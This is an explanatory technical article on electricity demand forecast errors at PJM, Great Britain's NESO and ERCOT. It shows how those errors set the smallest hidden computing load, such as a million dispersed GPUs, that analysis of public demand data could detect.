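# Electricity demand forecasting errors and the detection of dispersed computing loads

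## How grid operators measure and forecast demand

An electricity grid stores very little of the energy that passes through it, so the grid operator has to keep generation equal to consumption at every moment. PJM does this for 13 US states and Washington, DC, ERCOT for most of Texas, and NESO for Great Britain. Load, also called demand, is the electric power that customers draw at a given moment, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Operators forecast load because they have to decide in advance which power plants to run, and the forecasts always have some error. The size of that error limits what anyone can infer from demand figures and affects how large a load could join the grid without showing up in them.

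A desktop computer with a good graphics card draws roughly 300 W when busy. A million of them at ordinary addresses would draw 300 MW, or 0.3% of the load on a grid with a mean load of 100 GW. Smith and Kimmel (2026) report in *System Operations Report* that PJM's hourly forecasts missed by 1.63% on average in June 2026, more than five times the computers' share. Enough days of data might still reveal the computers, because those forecasts were too high on some days and too low on others, while a load that stays on pushes the error in the same direction every day.

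Proposals to verify limits on AI development need a way to detect large amounts of undeclared computing. Computers run on electricity, so demand data is an obvious place to look.

A *dispersed computing load* is the combined draw of many computers at ordinary connections, each too small for anyone to register it as a large load. The developer of a single 300 MW building has to ask the local utility for a connection, and the utility passes the information on to the grid operator. PJM asks its utilities every year for details of large load changes they know about and adjusts its forecast case by case, according to its manual on load forecasting (PJM, 2026). Boyd (2026), of PJM's planning staff, also compiled PJM's figures for actual data-center load from utility submissions. In the European Union, a site rated at 100 MW or more must report changes in its ability to consume, under the European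 Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 543/2013* (2013). A million machines on household and office circuits could draw as much as the 300 MW building without any of this reporting. Each customer's meter records the machine's few hundred watts only as part of the building's total consumption.

### Measuring load from the supply side

One might expect an operator to add up its customers' meters. In practice it meters the supply and infers the demand. For each utility's area, PJM uses this sum:

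load = net flow in over the tie lines + generation inside the area + a share of losses on the 500 kV lines

The US Energy Information Administration, a federal statistics agency, requires every operator that reports to it to balance its figures each hour. Demand plus net outflow over tie lines, which connect an area to its neighbors, must equal net generation. In one of the agency's examples, a solar plant produces 20 MWh in an hour, a battery takes 3 MWh, and a neighboring grid takes 5 MWh. Net generation is 17 MWh because the battery counts as −3, and demand is 17 − 5 = 12 MWh. The calculation does not use customer meter readings. The European definition has the same form. Load is generation plus imports, minus exports and power that goes into storage, and it includes losses in the wires.

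All the power that the million computers draw from the grid has to come from a generator or across a tie line, so the demand total includes it, along with the losses in delivering it. The total does not show how much of it comes from computers.

Some parts of the total are estimates. The Transmission System Demand series in NESO's *Historic Demand Data 2026* adds power stations' own consumption to national demand. NESO assumes this consumption is a constant 500 MW during British Summer Time and 600 MW the rest of the year. Austria's operator, APG, uses a schedule instead of measurements for plants it does not record individually, which are usually small.

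The larger gap in the data comes from generation behind the meter, on the customer's side, which the operator sees only as a change in net load. Rooftop solar is the main example. A house that uses 3 kW while its panels make 2 kW draws 1 kW from the grid, so the operator's data omit the other 2 kW of consumption. EIA (2020) says its own hourly figures have this limit. NESO describes small wind and solar installations as "invisible to NESO" and publishes a modelled estimate of their output because nobody knows the true value.

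Estimating real consumption requires adding estimated solar output to the measured load, so any error in the solar estimate carries over into the result. In *Calculating Great Britain's half-hourly electrical demand from publicly available data*, Wilson, Sharma and colleagues (2020) added together metered generation on the high-voltage network, the operator's estimates for small solar and wind, and net imports. They call the result an approximation, and it still omits plants outside the wholesale balancing system, including many combined heat and power units. If solar output at noon is 300 MW lower than the model assumed, net load is 300 MW higher than expected, which looks the same as a million new computers. Solar errors disappear at night, but errors in the estimates for small wind farms remain.

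### Public demand data

Outsiders have three main sources of demand data. In the United States, EIA's Hourly Electric Grid Monitor covers the Lower 48 states. Most operators there file each hour's demand within 60 minutes, and the next morning they file a fuller set that includes generation, flows to neighbors and the forecast for the new day. The demand data go back to July 2015, and figures for sub-regions of the largest operators go back to July 2018. In Europe, ENTSO-E, the association of transmission operators, runs a free public platform that publishes total load within an hour, along with forecasts for the day, week, month and year ahead. NESO publishes half-hourly figures for Great Britain. Because forecasts are published alongside actual demand, anyone can calculate the forecast errors.

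Faults in the data can make a difference of a few hundred megawatts unreliable. EIA publishes what the operators send, including outliers and gaps. Catalyst Cooperative's *EIA Form 930*, which documents a cleaned-up public copy of the data, notes that neighboring operators report different values for the flow between them, and that generation minus outflow sometimes differs greatly from the operator's reported demand. Figures also change after publication. PJM's utilities can freely edit their hourly loads for the current month and the three before it, so a claim based on last week's numbers may not hold after revisions. The hourly US data also don't split demand by type of customer, and EIA publishes separate figures for homes, shops and factories only by month.

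The spring of 2020 shows how much the measured change in demand depends on the baseline. After New York's schools and offices closed, the state's grid operator reported on March 25 that electricity use between 6 and 10 in the morning was 6 to 9% below typical patterns, a shift some twenty or thirty times larger in proportion than that of the million computers. Agdas and Barooah (2020), in *The COVID-19 pandemics impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply*, compared New York's raw daily demand from January to May with that of 2019. They found a steady decline through both springs, with almost identical trend lines, and concluded that any effect of the pandemic was not easy to see without correcting for weather. The two findings do not flatly contradict each other, because the operator had compared demand with typical load.

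### Making a forecast

PJM's short-term forecast starts with a weighted average of weather predictions from three vendors, and PJM adjusts the weights according to performance (PJM, 2023). Temperature matters most, but the forecast also uses cloud cover, wind and humidity. The other inputs are the calendar (season, day of the week, hour, holidays), measured load from recent days and from similar days in the past, and a forecast of behind-the-meter solar output (PJM, 2020).

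All of this goes into a set of models, which numbered 15 in the 2023 account. Some are neural networks, programs that fit a flexible curve to past data. The staff choose among the outputs according to the day. According to guidance in PJM (2018), operators often used the basic neural network or a blend of models on average days, a weather-optimized model for extreme temperatures, and a lookup of similar past days for holidays. Dispatchers then adjust the numbers by hand during their shift as they see how the day is going. The resulting forecast gives one figure in megawatts for each hour of the next seven days. ERCOT's forecast is similar, with 168 hourly values built from the weather forecast in each of its weather zones.

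A much simpler model shows why the weather dominates. Agdas and Barooah wrote hourly demand as

$$d_k = \alpha_H H_k^2 + \alpha_C C_k^2 + b_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, 168$$

Here $d_k$ is demand in hour $k$ of the week. $C_k$ is how many degrees the temperature is above the point at which people turn on cooling, or zero if it is below that point. $H_k$ similarly counts degrees below the point at which people turn on heating. The baseline $b_k$ is the part of demand that does not depend on weather, and the two coefficients are estimated from past data. The model was built to adjust a small Florida system's past demand for weather, but it can also forecast demand if a forecast temperature replaces the observed one.

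Suppose, using invented round numbers, that cooling starts at 65 °F, $\alpha_C$ is 50 MW per squared degree, and the baseline is 80,000 MW. A forecast temperature of 85 °F gives 80,000 + 50 × 20² = 100,000 MW. If the afternoon reaches 87 °F instead, demand is 80,000 + 50 × 22² = 104,200 MW. The two-degree error adds 4,200 MW, which is fourteen times the draw of the million computers. An error of 0.15 °F would change demand by about 300 MW, the same as that draw.

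Unlike this model, operators' models also take recent load as an input. If the million computers switch on one Monday, the next forecasts are too low. As the history fills with days on which the machines were running, the forecasts rise to include their load and the error gradually returns to its previous level. This happens faster if the model weights recent days more heavily. A day-ahead error can therefore reveal that a load has arrived, but is of little use for detecting one that has been there for a year.

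### Day-ahead, seasonal and multi-year forecasts

The *day-ahead forecast* is the operator's prediction of load for each hour of the next day. Outsiders can check it more often than any other forecast, with 24 new comparisons every day. PJM uses it to decide which power plants to start and when to let others shut for maintenance, and aims to stay within 3% of actual usage over the coming week.

A *seasonal-peak forecast* is a single number for the highest load of a coming summer or winter. PJM's outlook for summer 2026 put the peak at about 156,400 MW, as WDAD Radio reported. Each season gives only one result, which depends on whether a heat wave comes. For summer 2025, PJM predicted about 154,000 MW under normal peak conditions, but a June heat wave pushed the actual peak above 161,000 MW, according to the American Public Power Association. The 7,000 MW gap should not all be counted as forecast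 error, because the forecast assumed normal weather. Still, seasonal peaks that aren't adjusted for weather are poorly suited to detecting a 300 MW load.

A *multi-year forecast* uses different inputs. Weather cannot be predicted years ahead, so PJM runs its long-term model with the weather of many past years, which gives a range of possible peaks for each zone. The forecast growth comes from expected changes in the economy, in the stock and efficiency of appliances, and in rooftop solar, batteries and electric vehicles, and from the large projects that utilities have reported. The model covers 20 years, month by month. ERCOT's long-term forecast is hourly and covers 10 years in the 2024 edition shown on its *Load Forecast* page. A load that builds up over years would have to be detected against forecasts like these, which already include large growth. The American Public Power Association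 gives PJM's expected rise in the summer peak as about 85,000 MW over 15 years.

### Forecast error, its sign and its average

The *forecast error* for an hour is actual load minus forecast load, a definition Agdas and Barooah also use. A positive error means demand was higher than expected, so a new hidden load pushes the error up.

PJM's charts reverse the actual-minus-forecast convention, plotting over-forecasting above the zero line and under-forecasting below it. On June 3, 2026, temperatures were higher than forecast and load rose with them. Smith and Kimmel show the error at the peak hour as −5.46%, which would be +5.46% under the actual-minus-forecast convention. Anyone who mixes the two conventions could mistake a heat-driven rise in demand for a drop, or a new load for one that has disconnected.

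The usual summary of many errors is the *mean absolute percentage error*, or MAPE. For each hour one divides the size of the error, ignoring its sign, by the actual load, and then averages over the hours:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|A_i - F_i|}{A_i}$$

where $A_i$ is actual load and $F_i$ the forecast. Two made-up hours are enough to see how it behaves:

| | Forecast (MW) | Actual (MW) | Error (MW) | Size of error |
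|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 98,000 | 100,000 | +2,000 | 2.00% |
| Night | 81,200 | 80,000 | −1,200 | 1.50% |

The MAPE is (2.00 + 1.50) / 2 = 1.75%. The average signed error is (2,000 − 1,200) / 2 = +400 MW.

If the million computers had been running in both hours and the forecasts had stayed the same, actual load would have been 100,300 and 80,300 MW, and the errors +2,300 and −900 MW. The average signed error would have risen by 300 MW, the full amount of the added load, to +700 MW. The MAPE would have fallen from 1.75% to 1.71%, because the extra load reduces the night percentage error by more than it increases the afternoon one. Operators publish MAPE because they care about the size of their errors in either direction. Someone looking for a hidden load needs the signed error for each hour and has to compute it from the published forecasts and actual loads.

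## Measuring the day-ahead error and separating its causes

In an average hour, PJM's day-ahead forecast misses by about 1,500 MW, or 1.5% of load. NESO's misses by about 740 MW, or 2.8% of Britain's much smaller load. The million computers in the earlier example would draw 300 MW, a fifth of PJM's average error and two fifths of NESO's. Most of PJM's large misses come from the weather, and most of NESO's come from solar panels. Identifying and subtracting these errors improves the chance of detecting a hidden load in what remains.

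### Errors in PJM and Great Britain

Smith and Kimmel report two errors for each month: the hourly error, which is the MAPE over all hours, and the peak error, which covers only the highest hour of each day. In a later issue of the same PJM report, Smoker and Kimmel (2026) put the hourly error for July 2026 at 1.60% and the peak error at 1.77%. June's peak error was higher, at 2.09%. The hourly error varies by season. It was between 1.73% and 1.78% in every month from December to March, and was lowest in October 2025, when few buildings needed much heating or cooling.

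Converting these percentages to megawatts requires the mean load. *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), a presentation by PJM's independent market monitor, gives the average output of PJM's power plants in 2025 as 99,189 MW. PJM exports some of that power, so the average load is a little lower.

NESO publishes its error in megawatts, averaged over all half-hours. The error was 711 MW in October 2025 (NESO, *Monthly Incentives October 2025 Report*, 2025), 922 MW in June 2026 (NESO, *Incentives June 2026 (Q1) Report*, 2026) and 813 MW in July (NESO, 2026). The table's percentages use a mean demand of 26,422 MW, which the consultancy blog Watt-Logic (2026) calculated from British data for November 2024 to December 2025.

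| Operator | Period | Mean load (MW) | Mean absolute error (%) | Mean absolute error (MW) | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | Aug 2025 – Jul 2026, without Nov | about 99,000 | 1.5 | 1,500 | average of monthly figures |
| PJM | October 2025 | about 99,000 | 1.02 | 1,000 | Smith and Kimmel |
| PJM | December 2025 | about 99,000 | 1.78 | 1,800 | Smith and Kimmel |
| PJM | June 2026 | about 99,000 | 1.63 | 1,600 | Smith and Kimmel |
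| PJM | July 2026 | about 99,000 | 1.60 | 1,600 | Smoker and Kimmel |
| NESO | Aug 2025 – Jul 2026 | 26,422 | 2.8 | 737 | average of monthly figures |
| NESO | October 2025 | 26,422 | 2.7 | 711 | NESO |
| NESO | June 2026 | 26,422 | 3.5 | 922 | NESO |
| NESO | July 2026 | 26,422 | 3.1 | 813 | NESO |

The PJM rows for single months are approximate because they use mean loads for a whole year, and the summer rows are too low. A peak error of 1.77% on July 15, when load reached 159,021 MW, would have been about 2,800 MW. The PJM average omits November because RTO Insider's *PJM Operating Committee Briefs* (2025) gives a single figure for that month, 1.17%, which seems to describe the peaks.

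Smith and Kimmel score the forecast that PJM makes at 18:00 on the day before, while NESO scores the one it publishes between 09:00 and 10:00 that morning. PJM also makes a forecast at 10:00, and PJM (2026) lists seven days in January 2026 that this earlier forecast missed, including New Year's Day. The 18:00 forecast missed only four of them. Anyone who compares errors between operators, or tests for a hidden load with a downloaded forecast, has to know when the operator made the forecast.

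NESO's errors averaged 805 MW from April to July 2026, up from 608 MW for the same months of the previous five years. Watt-Logic, which is sharply critical of NESO, found a similar rise and attributes it to solar panels, batteries, electric-vehicle charging and other equipment that makes net demand harder to predict. NESO also attributes part of the problem to its own computer systems, which it moved to a new host in 2026. The move caused technical problems in its forecasting tools and delayed their replacements. This part of the error does not reflect how predictable British demand is, and an outside analyst who builds a separate model would avoid it.

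### Days that PJM missed by more than 3%

PJM's benchmark for its daily peak forecast is an error of no more than 3%, and its monthly reports list each day with a larger error and briefly explain it. The next table combines Smith and Kimmel's lists for January and June 2026 with Smoker and Kimmel's for March and July. Errors are actual demand minus forecast, so a plus means demand was higher than expected.

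| 2026 | Error at peak (%) | Error over the day (%) | PJM's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 12 | +3.56 | +1.74 | Colder than forecast |
| Jan 20 | −4.07 | −2.01 | Low demand after a holiday, despite colder weather |
| Jan 27 | −7.65 | −4.59 | Much warmer |
| Jan 28 | −5.41 | −4.24 | Much warmer |
| Mar 1 | −3.25 | −4.42 | Warmer |
| Mar 13 | +3.95 | +1.34 | Cooler in several zones |
| Mar 15 | +3.71 | +2.62 | Cooler in several zones |
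| Mar 19 | −5.98 | −5.50 | Much warmer |
| Mar 22 | +4.23 | +1.42 | Wrong temperature forecast in several zones |
| Jun 2 | +3.17 | +0.41 | Hotter |
| Jun 3 | +5.46 | +1.95 | Hotter |
| Jun 5 | −3.89 | −1.87 | Cooler in several zones |
| Jun 6 | −4.31 | −2.45 | Cooler, largely because of thunderstorms |
| Jun 9 | +3.99 | +3.82 | Less rain and cloud, so warmer |
| Jun 10 | +6.00 | +2.65 | Hot early, then storms that moved the peak forward |
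| Jun 18 | −7.47 | −2.81 | Much cooler |
| Jun 23 | −3.66 | −0.52 | More thunderstorms in the East |
| Jul 4 | −4.61 | −6.27 | Cooler and rainier in the West |
| Jul 8 | +3.97 | +2.41 | Hotter |
| Jul 15 | −3.47 | −2.39 | Cooler, with wildfire smoke |
| Jul 16 | −3.94 | −3.98 | Cooler, with wildfire smoke |
| Jul 21 | +3.60 | +3.40 | Warmer, and storms moved the peak forward |
| Jul 22 | +3.72 | +1.01 | Hotter |
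| Jul 28 | +3.40 | +0.05 | Hotter in the East |

PJM attributes 23 of the 24 misses to weather. It names temperature alone for fifteen, mentions rain, cloud or thunderstorms for six, and mentions smoke for two. The only exception is January 20, the day after Martin Luther King Jr. Day. Half of these large misses were over-forecasts and half were under-forecasts.

Misses come from weather that differs from the forecast. Storms are especially hard to forecast for because a few hours' difference in their arrival moves the peak to another hour. Hot weather alone does not cause a miss. According to ReliabilityFirst (2026), which oversees grid reliability in the region, preliminary data show that PJM set an all-time record of 168,158 MW on July 2, 2026. That day is not on the July list, so the forecast for its peak was within 3%, or about 5,000 MW.

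The error over the whole day is usually much smaller than the error at the peak. On July 28 the daily error was 0.05%, so positive and negative hourly errors must have canceled. Over the 24 days, the absolute error averaged 2.7% for the full day and 4.4% at the peak. A computing load that runs around the clock adds the same amount to every hour, so the daily average is better for detecting it. PJM is most at risk of running short at the peak, which is presumably why the peak has its own benchmark.

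### Weather error and model error

A load forecast can be wrong because the weather forecast was wrong or because the model predicted the wrong load from correct weather. ERCOT separates these causes with a *backcast*, a rerun of its current forecast model with the weather that actually occurred and the same calendar information. Since a backcast doesn't use forecast weather, ERCOT counts any gap between it and actual load as model error.

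With $A$ for actual load, $F$ for the forecast and $B$ for the backcast, the split for each hour is

$$A - F = (A - B) + (B - F)$$

The first bracket is the model part and the second is the weather part. In an invented example, the forecast is 68,000 MW, the backcast is 69,400 MW and actual load is 70,000 MW. The total error is 2,000 MW, of which the model accounts for 600 MW and the weather forecast for 1,400 MW. If 300 MW of new computers that neither calculation included were also running, actual load would be 70,300 MW and the model part would grow to 900 MW, while the weather part would stay at 1,400 MW. The computers would add 15% to the total error and 50% to the model part.

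ERCOT publishes monthly averages of both the day-ahead error and the backcast error. Subtracting the backcast average from the day-ahead average does not give the weather part, because the averages ignore signs and the weather part sometimes cancels some of the backcast error. If the two vary independently and have similar distributions, the squares of their averages add up to the square of the day-ahead average. A day-ahead MAPE of 2.5% and a backcast MAPE of 1.5% (again invented) would then imply a weather part of √(2.5² − 1.5²) = 2.0%, whereas subtraction would give 1.0%.

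The model part of the error includes the effects of unusual behavior, faulty data, any load that the model has never seen, and the model's own weaknesses. PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026) names two forecasting problems during the cold spell of December 12–16, 2025. Temperatures fell below the forecast, and PJM also had trouble modeling load in the first cold weather of the season. The second problem is a model weakness, since the recent days that feed PJM's models are all milder than a first cold spell.

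A backcast, like a day-ahead forecast, does not reveal a load that was already in the data used to fit the model. If ERCOT refits its model on months when the computers were already running, the backcast includes their consumption and the gap between backcast and actual demand closes. To detect a load that arrived last year, an analyst needs a model fitted only to data from before it arrived.

### How much load changes with temperature

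PJM gave a rough figure for weather sensitivity when it explained its worst forecast error of January 2026. It had forecast a peak of 147,347 MW for the morning of January 27, above the all-time winter record of 144 GW set on January 22, 2025. According to PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026), the forecast was reasonable because load had grown by about 2 GW since the record and the forecast effective temperature (air temperature adjusted for wind) was 2 °F lower than on the record day, which added about another 2 GW.

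In very cold weather, demand rises by about 1,000 MW for each degree Fahrenheit the temperature falls, or 1,800 MW per degree Celsius. At that rate, the million computers would add as much demand as a 0.3 °F drop in temperature. PJM's average hourly error of 1,500 MW corresponds to a temperature forecast that is wrong by 1.5 °F across the whole region.

January 27 was 6 °F warmer than forecast five days earlier, and the temperature forecasts stayed too cold all week, even a day ahead. PJM's final forecast for that morning's peak load was 7.65% too high. Romero Luna reports that load stayed below 140,000 MW during the storm, so the error was about 10,000 MW. At PJM's round figure of 1,000 MW per degree, a six-degree temperature error would explain about 6,000 MW of that. Weather could explain less, because the day-ahead temperature error may have been smaller than six degrees, or more, because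 the true value per degree that morning may have been higher than 1,000 MW.

Part of the rest probably came from closed buildings, which PJM also names as a cause. Smith and Kimmel's one-line explanation for the day mentions only temperature, so the count of 23 weather misses out of 24 makes the causes look simpler than they were. PJM says closures are hard to forecast. It must publish the day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m., but schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., and the morning peak comes between 7 and 9 a.m. No common source lists the closures, and PJM finds it hard to convert them into megawatts. PJM also says closures have become more common as more people work from home.

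The July smoke gives a looser estimate for summer. *July Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) reports that smoke from fires in Minnesota and Canada helped keep temperatures 2 to 7 °F below the day-ahead forecast. The July 15 peak forecast was 3.47%, or about 5,500 MW, too high. That implies roughly 800 to 2,800 MW per degree, a wide range because the smoke arrived unevenly and the temperature error varied by location. Smoke also reduces solar output, which raises net load and masks some of the drop in demand from cooler air.

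Demand barely changes with temperature in mild weather, when there is little heating or cooling. This is consistent with PJM's forecast errors being lowest in September and October. In PJM, a load that starts in autumn should therefore be easier to find than one that starts in January.

### Holidays, television, prices and solar panels

People's habits also move demand, and a backcast with perfect weather would still miss some of these changes. They differ greatly in size.

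**Holidays and the calendar.** On January 20, 2026, PJM's peak was 4.07% below the forecast. If load that morning was near the next day's peak of 135,121 MW, the error was around 5,500 MW. The weather was colder than forecast, which should have raised demand, so the holiday effect must have been larger than the error. In Britain, NESO has trouble after each clock change because its models have to readjust. In October 2025, the clocks changed on the 26th, and most areas then had a week of school holidays. NESO's five-year average error is highest in March, at 813 MW, compared with 525 MW in July. Watt-Logic dates the largest British error since April 2021, about 5.5 GW, to March 29, 2026, the day the clocks went forward. Spring sunshine may also have contributed.

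**Televised events.** During the 2026 football World Cup, NESO saw British demand fall during play and jump at half-time and full-time, most clearly when England played. It doesn't give the size of these changes in megawatts, but says the matches had a minimal effect on its overall accuracy. Kick-off times are public, and NESO had forecast some of the jumps.

**Response to prices.** NESO's Demand Flexibility Service pays customers to shift their consumption, and the day-ahead forecast does not include these shifts. In July 2026 the service was used on ten days and delivered 1,808 MWh, an average of 181 MWh a day, which the million computers would consume in 36 minutes. In October 2025 it delivered only 256 MWh over nine days. Electricity retailers also offer free power at short notice, usually for two hours, which raises demand. NESO noted such offers on four days that October. Two of those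 days were among the month's three worst for forecast error, though NESO attributes the errors mainly to solar.

On July 28, 2026, customers that PJM pays to stand by as a reserve cut their demand by 331 MW during a four-minute event. That is slightly more than the million computers draw, but it lowered average demand for the hour by only about 22 MW. Cryptocurrency miners in Texas make larger and longer cuts, shutting down in the hours that determine their transmission charges.

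Behind-the-meter solar is the largest cause of error in Britain. On July 12, 2026, solar output reached 15.8 GW and demand as NESO measures it fell to 12.9 GW. A 10% error in the solar forecast at such a moment puts the demand forecast off by about 1.6 GW, or 12%. In October 2025, NESO regularly revised its solar forecast by more than 3 GW during the day as weather forecasts changed, and it saw the same difficulty in several outside solar forecasts. Its newer solar models work well under a clear or fully overcast sky and less well when the cloud keeps changing. The June heat caused another problem because panels appeared to perform differently at extreme temperatures.

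British data from midnight to 4 a.m. avoid this source of error and still include demand from computers that run all night. However, electric-vehicle charging, which follows cheap tariffs, complicates the data for those hours.

### The shape of the distribution

The next step needs a standard deviation, and operators publish a mean absolute error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, the two are in a fixed ratio:

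$$\text{mean absolute error} = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,\sigma, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sigma \approx 1.25 \times \text{mean absolute error}$$

PJM's 1,500 MW becomes a standard deviation of about 1,900 MW, and NESO's 737 MW becomes about 920 MW. The formula assumes that the forecast has no bias. Some forecasts, including Germany's, are biased in one direction for long periods, and the analyst must remove that bias before using the ratio.

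PJM's list of missed days allows a rough test of the normal assumption. The peak error averaged 1.85% over January, March, June and July 2026, which implies a standard deviation of 2.3%. A normal distribution with that width predicts how many of the 123 days should exceed any given error:

| Peak error larger than | Days expected if errors are normal | Days that occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 24 | 24 |
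| 5% | 3.8 | 6 |
| 7% | 0.3 | 2 |

The normal distribution predicts the number of ordinary errors correctly but underestimates the number of large ones. The two days with errors above 7% are weak evidence of this, since a normal distribution would produce two or more such days about 4% of the time. The British data are stronger evidence. In thirteen months of half-hourly data, Watt-Logic found a mean error of 675 MW and a maximum of 4,931 MW, which is 5.8 standard deviations by the 1.25 rule. A normal distribution would produce an error that large in roughly one in 10,000 periods of that length, each containing about 19,000 half-hours.

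Extreme errors like this also depend heavily on data quality, and an apparent 5 GW miss may partly be a fault in the record of actual demand. NESO's record does not always match the one on the market's reporting service. Watt-Logic found that switching from one to the other barely changes the mean error, from 675 to 679 MW, but raises the maximum to 5,712 MW.

Large errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts because the weather forecast is nearly right on most days, but on a few days a storm or front arrives at the wrong time and the errors are several times larger. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW on nine days in ten and 3,000 MW on the tenth, the standard deviation over all days is √(0.9 × 1,000² + 0.1 × 3,000²) ≈ 1,340 MW, and the mean absolute error is about 960 MW. The ratio of the two is 1.4, compared with 1.25 for a single normal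 distribution. Errors beyond three standard deviations occur on 1.8% of days, compared with 0.27% for a normal distribution.

The 1.25 rule therefore probably underestimates the standard deviation, by an amount that depends on how large the errors are on the worst days. Since operators publish hourly forecasts and actual loads, it is better to calculate the standard deviation directly and use the rule only when a MAPE is all that is available. An analyst can often identify the worst days from weather records alone and set them aside. On the 99 days that met PJM's 3% benchmark in those four months, the peak error averaged 1.2%. Dropping days because their error was large would be a mistake, though, since that could remove the days on which a hidden load was easiest to see.

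Errors also come in runs. The 24 missed days in PJM include six pairs of consecutive days, such as June 2 and 3, and the two errors in each pair have the same sign. If the misses were random, we would expect about four pairs, half of them with opposite signs. The tendency of one day's error to resemble the previous day's is called *autocorrelation*. It can arise because a weather system that forecasters misjudge on Tuesday is often still there on Wednesday. Errors can also persist within a day. Watt-Logic found that on June 23, 2026, during the British heat wave, demand ran above the forecast from 8 in the morning onward, by more than 1,500 MW in the late afternoon. These errors looked like those from a large load that had switched on and stayed on.

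## Calculating the smallest sudden load that would show

The British forecast errors of June 23 ended with the heat wave. A computing load that switched on that morning and stayed on would have kept demand above the forecast on every later day. Averaging the errors over many days distinguishes the two cases, because the weather errors partly cancel. The *detection threshold* is the smallest load that such a test would find with a stated probability, at a stated rate of false alarms.

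The simplest case to calculate is a load that reaches full power on one known day and then draws constant power. The calculation also needs a forecast that is not updated after that day. Published day-ahead forecasts soon adapt to the new load, so the analyst would run a model fitted to data from before that day.

### From daily errors to a threshold

The daily error is the average of a day's 24 hourly errors, actual demand minus forecast. If it varies around zero with a standard deviation σ when there is no hidden load, then with a hidden load of L megawatts it varies around L instead. The mean of n daily errors varies around the same value, but with a smaller standard deviation, *s*, called the standard error of the mean.

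The test flags a load when the mean error exceeds a cutoff. A normally distributed quantity lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time, so a cutoff of 1.645*s* produces a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no load. A load exactly as large as the cutoff would push the mean error past it only half the time. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the load has to exceed the cutoff by another 0.842*s*. The threshold is therefore

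$$L_{\min} = (z_\alpha + z_\beta)\,s, \qquad s = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the multiple for false alarms (1.645) and $z_\beta$ the multiple for detection probability (0.842). The last expression reduces the number of days to allow for autocorrelation, with r as the correlation between one day's error and the next.

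The two multiples add up to 2.49, so the threshold is about 2.5 standard errors. Allowing only 1% false alarms and requiring a 95% chance of detection increases the sum to 2.326 + 1.645 = 3.97, which raises every threshold by about 60%.

### A worked example on a 100 GW grid

The example uses a grid with a mean load of 100 GW, about the size of PJM. Three of its inputs are assumptions or choices:

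- a daily error with a standard deviation of 1.5%, or 1,500 MW
- a correlation of 0.3 between one day's error and the next
- 5% false alarms and 80% detection

After one day there is nothing to average, so the threshold is 2.49 × 1,500 ≈ 3,730 MW. After 30 days, the effective number of days is 30 × 0.7/1.3 = 16.2, the standard error is 1,500/√16.2 = 373 MW, and the threshold is 930 MW. After a year, the effective number of days is 197, the standard error is 107 MW, and the threshold is 270 MW. A 300 MW load from the million computers would have an 80% chance of being detected after about 287 days.

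The 1.5% figure is close to estimates from PJM's errors. By the 1.25 rule, PJM's hourly errors have a standard deviation of about 1.9%. Averaging over 24 hours cannot make errors more variable, so 1.9% is an upper limit for the daily figure. On the 24 days when PJM's forecast missed by more than 3%, the full-day error averaged about 0.6 times the peak error. Multiplying the peak error's standard deviation of 2.3% by that ratio gives 1.4%, which is probably a little low because PJM listed those days for their large peak errors.

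However, PJM's forecasts learn from recent days, while the forecast in this test must be frozen, because recent errors would carry the hidden load into it. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026) gives an idea of how much accuracy that loses. Its forecasting model had a MAPE of 2.13% on PJM load, and removing the component that describes how the remaining errors persist over time raised the MAPE by 64%, to about 3.5%. If freezing raised the daily standard deviation to 2.5% and the correlation to 0.6 (both picked only to show the sensitivity), the thresholds would be 2.3 GW after 30 days and 0.65 GW after a year.

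The formula also assumes that the analyst knows what the average error would be without the load. In practice, the analyst estimates it from an earlier period, and that estimate has its own standard error. With a year of data before the switch-on date and a year after, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √2 times as large, which raises the one-year threshold from 0.27 to 0.38 GW.

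### Allowing for errors that persist

If Tuesday's error tends to resemble Monday's, two days of data contain less than two days' worth of information. Zięba (2010), in *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data*, starts from the exact variance of a mean of n correlated values:

$$s^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{n-k}{n}\,\rho_k\right]$$

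Here $\rho_k$ is the correlation between errors k days apart. In the simplest model of persistence, each error is a fraction r of the previous one plus a new random part, so $\rho_k = r^k$. When n is much larger than the number of days over which errors stay correlated, the weights (n − k)/n are close to 1 and the sum is nearly r/(1 − r). The bracket becomes 1 + 2r/(1 − r) = (1 + r)/(1 − r), which gives the effective number of days in the threshold formula. This approximation fails for very short periods, giving 0.54 effective days instead of 1 when n = 1.

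The one-year threshold depends on r, though less than on the size of the daily error. With the other inputs unchanged, it would be 195 MW for r = 0, 266 MW for r = 0.3, 338 MW for r = 0.5 and 465 MW for r = 0.7.

PJM's six same-sign pairs of missed days provide a weak check on r. If the peak errors were normal with a standard deviation of 2.3%, the 123 days would be expected to contain about two such pairs for r = 0, five for r = 0.3 and six for r = 0.4. Six pairs are too few to determine r, and they come from errors in daily peaks, not daily averages.

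Results from other studies differ on how strong the correlation is. *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts* (Möbius, Watermeyer and colleagues, 2023) found strong autocorrelation in the hourly errors of Germany's day-ahead forecasts in every year from 2016 to 2019. *Distribution System Load and Forecast Model* (2014) treats forecast errors as independent. It adds up the sizes of the correlations at all time lags and finds that at most 10% of the total lies outside lag zero. With r = 0.3, that share would be 46%. The difference may come from scale. Errors for a small part of a network depend largely on what a few customers do, whereas errors for a whole grid come mostly from weather systems that can last for days.

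An analyst still needs the correction when using 8,760 hourly errors instead of 365 daily ones. Zięba shows that sampling more often over a fixed period adds less and less information, so the effective number of observations approaches a ceiling. If the correlation between errors falls to 0.3 after a day, the ceiling for one year is about 220, compared with 197 for daily readings.

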